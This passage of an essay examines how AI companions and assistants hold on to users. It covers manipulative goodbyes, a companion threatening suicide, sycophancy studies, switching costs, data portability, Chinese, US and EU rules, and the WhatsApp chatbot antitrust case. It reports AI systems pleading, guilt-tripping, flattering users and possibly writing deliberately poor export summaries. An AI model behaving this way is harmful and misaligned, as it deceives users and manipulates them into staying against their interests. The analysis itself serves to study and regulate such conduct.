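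But the hint didn't raise the intention to quit at all, even though it kept people talking longest. The suggestion that the user was leaving too soon, the most common tactic in the real apps, didn't raise it significantly either. Suppose a company tries all five messages and keeps whichever one holds people longest without losing subscribers. It will drop the arm-grabbing and the pleading, and keep the hint. The threat of exit would then have made the app more pleasant, but it would also have left the company with the tactic that best delays people who intend to leave.

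One explanation is that people don't recognise the hint as manipulation. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting" it. Yet participants who read the hint rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, although they didn't hold it against the app. Recognising the motive may still help. In the summary of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they see manipulative intent.

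Intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, especially when the app is imaginary and they lose nothing by quitting it. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years may take "Please don't leave, I need you!" more seriously than a stranger would. Guilt explained none of the extra time in the Jessie experiment. The researchers had thought this might happen, because people usually feel guilty about leaving someone they are close to, and participants had known the companion for only fifteen minutes.

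### Longer relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman wanted to break up with a possessive Character.AI character that had told her what to wear to a party. It replied that it would kill itself if she left, which frightened her. The relationship is over, but she is now scared to try another.

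Gentler messages gave people more doubts about leaving. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, and each time she swore that she did. She came to think it might need company more than she did.

A user who believes that her companion will suffer without her has a new reason to stay, and if the belief is false, the app has deceived her into staying. Chen and Hiniker studied sixteen volunteers and found some of them through the volunteers' public posts about their companions, so the study can't show how often this happens.

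Developers can test for some of this before releasing a product. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, checks whether a model respects a user's wish to leave. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite let the user leave without pressure.

### Wanting more of what they like less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in users' wish to leave. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

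Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can stop enjoying cigarettes and still crave them. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew slightly over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The four weeks brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

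Compared with the farewell study, this is better evidence that a companion can strengthen the wish to stay without giving people more of what they enjoy. It isn't conclusive, since old friends are also less exciting than new ones and harder to lose. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a good friendship people feel increasingly understood, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. A few minutes a day with a chatbot assigned by a researcher may also be too little to do anyone much good.

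Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm by the same measure. The problem extends beyond companion apps. A third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Why people go back to flattery

An assistant can also draw people back by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose model took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also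 trusted the model 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

This comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the other model told people they were wrong for eight messages in a row, and many of us would avoid a friend who did that. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral model, which set out several points of view without taking sides. In one of their five studies, which involved 3,075 people in total, 500 people had three short exchanges with each of three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which model they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

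Having tried the alternatives, then, most people still picked the flatterer, which supports the worry that flattering assistants will outlast candid ones.

In another of the studies, a three-week trial, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of the three models or used none. By the end, people who used the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral model, though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over a year.

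In a separate study, after just one conversation with the sycophantic model, people expected that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort. That expectation makes the alternative to the app look worse. A user who expects to work harder to make her sister understand her will put up with more from an app before she leaves it.

### Whether the choice would survive reflection

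The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic model may have known what they wanted. After a bad day, a person can reasonably prefer sympathy to advice. These participants tended to say that the model understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. They had also spent only minutes with it, so weeks of influence can't have produced their choice.

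On the other hand, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments chose just after a model had told them they were right, and nobody had told them that it was designed to agree. They often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "honest", and someone who picks a flatterer because they mistake it for a fair judge hasn't chosen to be flattered.

One way to tell the difference is to correct the mistake and ask again, as Salvi and colleagues did with their e-book buyers. To test for sycophancy, researchers could show a man who has quarrelled with his sister how the same model answers when she describes the quarrel. If it tells her that she is right too, he may want a different adviser. If he still prefers this one because he only wanted comfort, his preference looks much more like his own.

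Another way to find out whether users want to leave is to ask them in advance. An app could ask a user whether it should let her go at once when she says goodnight. If she says yes but then stays for an hour whenever the app hints at a secret, the hour is poor evidence of what she wants. To test whether she wants to keep the companion at all, she could stop using it for two weeks and then decide. Her opinion of the relationship afterwards matters more than whether she missed it, since she would miss a friend too.

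Experiments can also estimate how many people's wishes an app has changed. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a clinging companion and another 1,000 to a companion that lets them go. Three months later, 600 people in the clinging group want to continue, compared with 450 in the other. The clinging probably made about 150 more people want to continue, but nobody can tell which of the 600 they are.

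A regulator could still act on that difference by banning the clinging messages, without telling any user that her wish to stay isn't really hers. This partly avoids the dilemma that Kukathas put to Okin about overruling women whose upbringing had shaped what they wanted. But changing what people want isn't always wrong. Piano lessons make some pupils want more lessons, and a companion might keep people because it is funny. The researchers would also have to find out whether the people who stayed were glad they had, and whether their lives went better or worse than the other group's.

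### What users say they gain

Many users have good reasons to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists possible benefits including better emotional well-being, more autonomy and improved relationships with other people. Earlier research by De Freitas found that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants described this. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made this up, but for that moment she no longer felt lonely. An autistic man said his companion, which told him about similar trouble with its own family, helped his mental health and was well worth the $40 he paid.

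The same man had also wanted to leave Kindroid, one of his companion apps, but failed. The companions drew him back because they looked so lifelike when they waved or moved their mouths to speak. His wish to stay and his wish to leave both seem to be his own. A ban on pleading farewells would not make the companions less lifelike, and a ban on lifelike companions might take away something that helps him.

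### Leaving and dependence in Chinese law

China now has separate rules on leaving an AI companion and on becoming dependent on one. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction.

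Article 19 requires an app to give users a convenient way to leave, such as a button, a spoken command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the app must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. Replying "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably break this rule, even if she was curious to hear it. Inspectors could check an app by sending it 200 goodbyes and reading the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

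Article 8 covers apps that make people stop wanting to leave, which Article 19 does not address. It forbids providers to cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. It also forbids them to manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Other articles ban services designed to replace real social interaction and require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

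The Chinese government evidently thinks a companion app's influence can be unacceptable even when the user is free to leave, because it did not rely on Article 19 alone. But Article 8 is much harder to apply, because there is no agreed measure of "excessively" and a provider may struggle to tell a dependent user from a fond one. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which gives a cautious company reason to do more than the rules require.

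The measures also exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. A lonely user may be talking to exactly that kind of product.

### When the provider ends the relationship

In July 2026, the month the measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew custom companions. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but Latham & Watkins describes no such ban for adults. The companies may have found it safer to withdraw the companions than to work out which users were minors and which were dependent on them.

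People who lost their AI companions to restrictions had not chosen to leave, and the Chinese users in *When AI Companions Disappear* thought such restrictions were too blunt. A right to exit does not help them, because it protects people who want to leave. But anyone who values exit because it lets people judge for themselves should object when a company takes a companion away from a happy adult, as well as when an app traps an unhappy one.

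*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions and found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended partly on who they thought had caused the loss and whether they believed it was final. The study also found that no major platform had deliberately designed a way to end these relationships. It recommends giving users clear closure instead of leaving them unsure what has happened.

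China's measures help a little with this. A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance if it can, and users must be able to copy their chat history. This gives people time to say goodbye and a record to keep, but they still have no say in whether the companion is shut down.

### Reminders in American law

American states have mostly relied on requiring companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. According to Karpas, legislators in nearly every state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, and most focus on disclosure. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder and a suggestion to take a break every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both laws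 require companies to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Neither law has an equivalent of Article 19, so a companion could give every reminder on time and still beg the user not to go. Other laws may apply, since De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that subvert or impair consumers' autonomy.

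Reminders that a companion is an AI probably do little for most users. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few people are unaware that they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants sent his companion photos of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He knew it was virtual and was still deeply moved. A reminder of that after three hours would tell him nothing new. It might be more useful to tell him that three hours had passed, because people lose track of time.

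New York's newer act, from October 2026, concerns minors. Stricter rules for children fit the graded claim if children find a plea harder to resist than adults do. Nobody has tested this with farewells, since De Freitas and colleagues studied only adults. But adults stayed to hear what Jessie wanted to say, and a law limited to minors doesn't protect them. Requiring companions to let users go when they say goodbye would protect both groups, and no one would have to decide which users were dependent.

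## What it costs to switch from one AI assistant to another

An AI companion may still be hard to replace even if its user can easily end a conversation, because the company keeps everything the companion has stored about her. Attachment adds to the difficulty, but even someone with no feelings for her assistant has to move her records and get used to another product.

Suppose a caterer has paid for the same assistant for two years. It has stored her prices, her regular clients' allergies and her preferred email tone, along with several hundred menus and contracts. She has connected it to her calendar and inbox, and she has learned which jobs it does badly and how to word her requests for the others. A rival now looks better. The figures are invented to illustrate what switching might involve.

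| Cost of leaving | Amount | How the company could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the new assistant what the old one remembers | 5 hours | Offering no export |
| Moving files and reconnecting accounts | 3 hours | Storing files in a format rivals can't read |
| Learning how the new assistant works | 6 hours | Making ordinary commands needlessly unusual |
| Correcting it until its work suits her | 6 hours | Hiding what the old one inferred about her tastes |
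| Ending the subscription | 5 minutes, plus the unused part of a year's fee | Hiding the cancel button or charging an exit fee |

Switching would take her about 20 hours. If the rival saves her half an hour a week, she needs 40 weeks to recover that time, and by then a third assistant may be better than both. Knowing this, she may sensibly keep the assistant she has. New assistants appear so often that users have plenty of alternatives, but also less time to recover the hours they spend on each switch.

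### Which costs count against the company

Tennessee attorney general Jonathan Skrmetti and legal scholar Kevin Frazier warn in *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that the more an assistant learns about its users, the less inclined they will be to leave. They imagine a parent who asks ChatGPT how to treat a young daughter's cold and later asks for fun places to visit in Nashville. ChatGPT remembers the daughter, so it suggests the zoo instead of the bars downtown.

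That memory makes the assistant harder to leave, but it also makes its answers better. A dentist who has treated a family for ten years has a similar advantage over a new one, and nobody accuses her of trapping her patients. They could fairly complain if she refused to send their X-rays to another dentist, because that would make leaving harder without improving their care.

A company is to blame for a difficulty in switching if it could cheaply reduce that difficulty without making the product worse. This is a better test than whether the company created the difficulty, because a company can create one by doing nothing. An assistant whose maker never got round to building an export button is as hard to leave as one whose maker decided against it. By this test, the caterer could complain about a missing export button, but not about having to learn a new assistant's quirks.

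Blame is also a separate question from how strict the rules should be. The only doctor on an island hasn't trapped anyone, yet his patients need more protection from bad advice than people who can choose among fifty doctors. Under the graded claim, all 20 of the caterer's hours count in deciding how her assistant may influence her, including the hours that are nobody's fault. The assistant's maker might object that this punishes the company for making something useful. But a rule against hidden sponsorship, for example, is a small burden on a company that never planned any.

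### Cheap at first

Competition partly determines whether the "invest then harvest" pattern that Burnat and Davidson describe hurts customers. Suppose it costs an AI company $100 a year to serve a customer, she needs an assistant for two years, and switching would cost her $60. In the second year the company can charge her almost $160, because moving to a rival that charges $100 would cost her $160 in all. Companies foresee this and compete for her at the start, until the first year's price falls to about $40. Over the two years she pays $200, the same as if switching were free.

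In this example, lock-in costs her nothing overall. She would be worse off if few companies competed for her at the start, because none would have to offer the discount. She can also lose when the company profits from influence instead of a higher price. Suppose it keeps the second year's price at $100 but recommends sponsors' products, which earns it $20 and costs her $55 in bad purchases. She stays because switching would cost $60. Competition for new customers can get her an earlier discount of at most $20, so she is still $35 worse off.

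*Breaking Free*, a 2026 report by the Norwegian Consumer Council, gives a harsher account. It describes "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for how digital services get worse. A platform first attracts users with a good service at a low price. Once they are locked in, it makes the service worse for users to benefit advertisers and sellers, and finally it takes more from the advertisers and sellers too. The council's examples include Facebook, which gradually showed people fewer posts from friends and more advertising. The council thinks generative AI is likely to follow the same pattern.

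People stay on Facebook largely because their friends are there, but a caterer's AI assistant would work just as well if nobody she knew used it. She is tied to it mainly by her own history with it, which is easier to move than a circle of friends.

### Whether people already use a second assistant

Leaving is much easier for someone who already knows another product. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) reports a study of the worldwide outage of Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 4 October 2021, which lasted about six hours. In tracking data from panels in the United States and Spain, people who already used alternatives moved to them at roughly ten times the rate of those who didn't. Among Meta's heaviest users, part of the change lasted, and the share of time they spent on its services fell further over the next four weeks.

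Valet suggests that people stay with a service partly because they know little about the alternatives, and that even a short disruption can teach them about those alternatives. If this is true of AI assistants, a free trial of a rival might do more to help users leave in practice than a better cancel button.

However, the study concerns social media and messaging, and doesn't show how many people use several AI assistants. A high number would support the exit view, though that would depend on what people used the second assistant for. If the caterer asks another assistant for recipe ideas but keeps every client record in the first, she is only a little freer to leave than before. Researchers could usefully ask people whether they had moved their main work to another assistant in the past year, or had tried to and given up.

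Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* suggests that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their history. This is a journalist's impression, but Google presumably shared it, since it built a tool for importing memory and chats.

### What an import tool carries over

Google announced that tool in March 2026 in *Make the switch*, and its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how the tool works. To move memories, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers about her. She pastes that summary into Gemini. To move her conversations, she downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini in files of up to 5 gigabytes. This can take a day, after which she can continue her old chats in Gemini.

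Claude imports memories in much the same way. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises people to switch ChatGPT to its slower "Thinking" mode before asking for a summary, because the summary will be more thorough. What a user takes with her therefore depends partly on how she asks for it.

A caterer who switches assistants might ask the old one to summarize what it knows about her for the new one, but the company behind the old assistant has a reason to keep her as a customer. If the summary omits that she never works on Sundays, she might not notice until the new assistant books a wedding on one. The omission could be innocent, but a company could also train its assistant to write poor summaries, and users would struggle to tell the difference. Her archive of old chats gives some protection because it contains the original conversations.

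Google's instructions cover memories and chats but not connected accounts, so the caterer would have to link her calendar and inbox again. Her habits don't transfer, and neither does the old model's manner, which Rui's owner minded losing. If importing cut the first item in her table from five hours to one and the corrections from six hours to four, she would still need 14 hours to move and 28 weeks to recover that time.

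In April 2026, Gemini's import feature was open only to adults with personal accounts, and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google doesn't explain why in its instructions. People in all of these places have a legal right to move their data, but they couldn't use the most convenient way to do it.

Companies have every reason to help people arrive and little reason to help them leave. Portability laws try to supply the second reason.

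### What portability law covers

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person obtain the personal data she has "provided" to a company, in a structured, commonly used format that software can read. She may pass it to a competitor, and the company must send it directly if technically feasible. The right applies when software processes the data with her consent or under a contract with her. Britain kept this right after leaving the EU.

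In their 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities read "provided" broadly to include what the caterer typed and what the company observed, such as when she logged in, but not what the company inferred. The right to portability therefore covers her message that a client was late in paying, but not the assistant's conclusion that she is anxious about money and responds well to reassurance. She can ask to see that conclusion under a separate right of access, but the company need not supply it in a format that a rival's software can use.

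California's privacy law goes further by counting inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask for those inferences.

The import prompts may also transfer more than the GDPR requires, because the old assistant can include its guesses about the user in the summary. She may not want to transfer all of them. The guess that she prefers short answers will save her time, while the one about reassurance mainly helps whoever wants to influence her. Letting her read the guesses and choose which to transfer would serve her better than transferring everything.

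Skrmetti and Frazier want American states to require "free and frictionless movement" between models, without prescribing how. They argue that legislators should act soon, because companies' objections about expense, technical difficulty and trade secrets will get stronger as their systems gather more information.

Portability may also help people who stay. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a business with evidence of harm can recover half as much from the seller when the switching cost is 1 as when switching is free, and a tenth as much when the cost is 9. The company would likewise take the caterer's complaint about invented allergy advice more seriously if it knew that she could move by Friday.

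### Cancelling in America, Europe and Britain

Cancellation rules deal with the last row of the caterer's table. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have made cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it in full. The court held that the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires, as the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) explains; the court did not object to easy cancellation itself.

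The FTC reopened its negative option rulemaking in March 2026. According to Regulatory Oversight (2026), the FTC included no draft rule in its notice and asked whether the country needs one. ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that an amended rule is probably years away. A narrow rule from 1973 remains in force. It mainly covers product-of-the-month clubs, and FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to only 25 sellers.

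American subscribers still have some protection. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers to disclose their terms, get customers' express consent and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC still enforces it. In October 2026 the agency and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly for failing to explain properly how to cancel automatic refills (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, October 13, 2026). About 30 states also have their own automatic renewal laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

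The EU has required online sellers to display a withdrawal button since 19 June 2026, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). The button lets customers use their existing right to back out within 14 days. The law firm Freshfields notes that no such duty exists for later cancellations, so the button doesn't help someone who has subscribed for two years. Some countries have their own rules for this, and Germany requires a visible cancellation button that customers can use without an account, according to Inside Privacy. Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for consumer protection, said he would propose a Digital Fairness Act before the end of 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026).

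Britain's new rules are more thorough, and the government plans to bring them into force in January 2027. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* describes the main duties. Customers who subscribed online must be able to cancel online, without unnecessary steps. Companies may make a last offer or ask for feedback, as long as customers can still leave quickly. They must also send a reminder before a renewal payment at least once every six months. Customers must get 14 days to change their minds after a free trial becomes a paid subscription or a long contract renews.

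The reminders may matter more than the button, because they prompt subscribers to think about whether to continue.

But these rules would help the caterer only if she signed a new contract. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* explains that earlier contracts stay under the old rules, and the regulations were still in draft in early December 2026. The rules also exclude free subscriptions. People who use an assistant's free version have no payments to stop, but their history may be just as hard to move.

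All this law addresses only five minutes of the 20 hours in the caterer's table. Yet small obstacles can keep many people paying. In its August 2026 press release, *PM starts roll out of 'everyday fixes' on the cost of living*, the British government estimates that people spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, averaging £14 a month each. This implies about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the country's 155 million. The figures cover every kind of subscription, and some people have probably forgotten to cancel.

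### Assistants built to be left

Designers could do more than the law requires. An assistant could keep its memory in a plain file on the user's computer, and any other assistant could read that file with her permission. She could correct the file herself and move it in seconds. A company could also let her use a rival assistant alongside its own for a month, with both using the same file, before she chose between them.

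A more radical design would make the assistant gradually less necessary. It might show the caterer how to work out what a menu costs, then check her figures, and eventually leave the job to her. This suits a tutor, whose pupils are supposed to outgrow it. But the caterer may be paying for the assistant to avoid doing this work herself, in which case an assistant that did less each month would be a worse product for her. She should be able to choose whether to have the lessons.

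A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to avoid such designs. But someone who fears getting stuck may hesitate to start, and a new company could attract that person by promising that leaving will be easy. Easy exit may reduce the early bargains. In the two-year example, free switching would raise the first year's price from $40 to $100, which is bad for anyone who wanted an assistant for only one year.

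The more serious objection is about privacy. Two years of conversations can reveal a person's debts, illnesses and quarrels, and an export puts all of this in one file. A thief who gets into the caterer's account could download it, and so could a violent husband who knows her password. The file also includes information about other people, such as her clients' allergies. They told her about these so that she could feed them safely, and didn't agree to share them with two AI companies. Skrmetti and Frazier accept that a company may have good reason to block a transfer that would expose data to people who can't be trusted.

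Moving can also leave her private information with more companies. Google saves imported chats and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models, though users can delete them. Unless she deletes her history at the old company, both companies will have it.

When a user moves her profile to a new AI assistant, the new company may start with a stronger hold on her than the old one had. The new assistant could know on the first evening that she worries about money late at night, which the old one took two years to learn. Portability does weaken the new company's hold in one respect, since it can't count on keeping her if she can take the profile away again. But the company could also use the profile to manipulate her before she has any reason to leave.

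One remedy is to transfer less data. The caterer could import a page about her prices and how she likes her emails written, leave out the chats, and delete the old account once she was sure she had what she needed. She would spend more time teaching the new assistant, but she would decide what it learned.

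## Dominant platforms and people with nowhere else to go

The caterer can take her records elsewhere because several companies sell AI assistants. Her right to leave would be worth less if one company controlled how people reach assistants, or if every assistant flattered her and steered her towards sponsors in the same way. It would also be worth less with a service she used mainly for the people on it, such as a messaging app, because she couldn't move her sister and her clients to another one.

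A new competitor solves only some of these problems. It helps someone whose only assistant is bad, unless it copies that assistant. A new messaging app doesn't help someone if nobody she knows has it.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, which it owns. The Italian Competition Authority began an investigation that July because it thought Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on WhatsApp users. Other companies could still offer assistants on WhatsApp through the interface that businesses use to message customers. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025).

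On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban rival general-purpose assistants from that interface, and ChatGPT had to leave by 15 January 2026. Its users could keep using it in OpenAI's own app. But OpenAI warned them that WhatsApp did not support chat exports, so they had to link their accounts before the deadline to keep their old conversations.

WhatsApp said that chatbots had put "a strain on our systems", Pinsent Masons reports. PPC Land suggests that money mattered too, because Meta charges businesses for several kinds of message but had no way to charge for a chatbot's. Charging for chatbots' messages or limiting them might have dealt with both problems without a ban.

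Meta's other argument was that nobody needs WhatsApp to reach a rival chatbot. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* quotes the company as saying that people can find assistants through app stores, search engines, email services and operating systems. This is true for many people. A student who dislikes Meta AI can install ChatGPT in a minute, so the ban did not leave him without an alternative.

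It is less true of his grandmother, who has learned to use WhatsApp and little else on her phone. She would have to find another app, install it and open an account, while Meta AI is already on her screen. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Italian authority thought the matter urgent partly because consumers are reluctant to switch. Small companies probably had more to lose from the ban than OpenAI did, because people who have never heard of Luzia or Poke, two small assistants that were on WhatsApp, will not search for them in an app store. The ban therefore threatened the alternatives people might have had in a few years more than the ones they already had.

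### What the regulators did

Italy acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban there, as the Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) explains. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case the same month. It extended the case to Italy in April 2026, and the Italian authority then closed its investigation, according to the news agency Radiocor.

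Meta meanwhile offered compromises, readmitting rivals for a fee in March 2026 and offering them one free month in May, according to Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission thought the fee was so high that it kept rivals out as effectively as the ban had. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

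The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission had used this power only once before under the current law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the Commission acted quickly because the market might otherwise have "tipped" before the investigation ended, meaning that one company might have got too far ahead for anyone to catch up. She added that half of the companies that had complained were American.

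ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026). It returned only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain, the fee, and rivals not needing WhatsApp. But the Commission had to show only that Meta had broken the law "at first sight". The law firm Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether rivals really need access to WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. It also notes that in 2001 a court suspended a similar order against the company IMS Health within months.

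Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), and its complaint about who pays is fair. A bakery that pays to message its customers on WhatsApp may well wonder why OpenAI doesn't have to. Charging AI companies only enough to cover Meta's costs would address the complaint, but somebody would have to calculate that price, and the Commission wanted to act quickly.

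### When the competitors are all alike

Even with ten assistants on WhatsApp, a user would gain little from switching if all ten influenced her in the same way. Hirschman noticed that competition can then protect bad products. Suppose two assistants have a million subscribers each, and both flatter people. Every year 100,000 subscribers to each get tired of this and move to the other. Neither company's income falls, so neither has a reason to change. The customers might have achieved more by complaining together than by switching.

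Assistants seem most alike in their flattery. The sycophantic models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from several companies. Companies can arrive at this independently, because any company that trains its models on users' ratings, as OpenAI has, is likely to produce a model that flatters users.

Different assistants can also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. This similarity hardly matters for metaphors, but a woman who asks a second assistant whether to leave her job may mistake what is mostly a repeat of the first opinion for an independent one.

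Platforms differ more in how they treat someone who wants to leave. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, most of PolyBuzz's replies to a goodbye were manipulative and none of Flourish's were. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules on persuasion also differ.

A user can switch away from a clinging AI companion, but she may find flattery harder to escape. She also has to know which products differ. Someone who hasn't noticed that an assistant favours sponsored books won't know to look for one that doesn't. Independent testers could help by publishing results for every popular assistant each year, as consumer magazines do for washing machines.

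Similarity between AI assistants can be good. If every assistant refuses to help build a bomb, a user who wants that help has nowhere else to go, which is the purpose of refusing.

### Leaving the large providers

Someone who distrusts all the large providers could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its maker can't alter or withdraw a copy she has already downloaded.

She now loses little capability by doing this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A programmer with very hard problems might notice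 the three-month gap, but the caterer probably would not when she priced a menu.

The effort of setting up an alternative affects how much harm a user will put up with before leaving. Suppose an assistant is worth 30 to her, its rival is worth 10, and the trouble of switching counts as 10. In a simple model, the assistant could do her 30 units of harm before she left (30 − 10 + 10). If she could also run an open model worth 24, but the trouble of getting it to work counted as 15, she would leave once the harm passed 21 (30 − 24 + 15). If a hosting company ran the open model for her and reduced that trouble to 5, the limit would fall to 11. In this invented example, better hosting lowers the limit by 10, while closing the remaining gap in quality would lower it by only 6 more.

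A hosting company could secretly change the model or instruct it to favour a sponsor. But several companies can host the same open model, so she could leave a bad host and keep the assistant. Rui's owner lacked this kind of exit. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, another company could have kept running it after OpenAI stopped, and Rui might have survived the move.

Open weights don't remove habits that a model learned in training. A flattering model still flatters people when it runs on their own computers, though a skilled user can retrain it. A fraudster can use the same freedom to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. An open model can therefore be a good exit for its user and still be dangerous to other people.

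### Staying because everyone else does

A better product may not be enough to draw people away from a messaging app or a social network. These services have network effects, meaning they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. The European Commission thinks this makes it hard for people to leave WhatsApp.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues measured how strongly other people's choices keep users on a platform. They first asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked what each student would pay, or want in return, for all the participating students at the college to deactivate together. The researchers could act on the answers, so students had a reason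 to be honest.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| What a user wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to quit, including herself | $28 | $10 |
| What a student without an account would pay for the users to quit | $67 | $39 |

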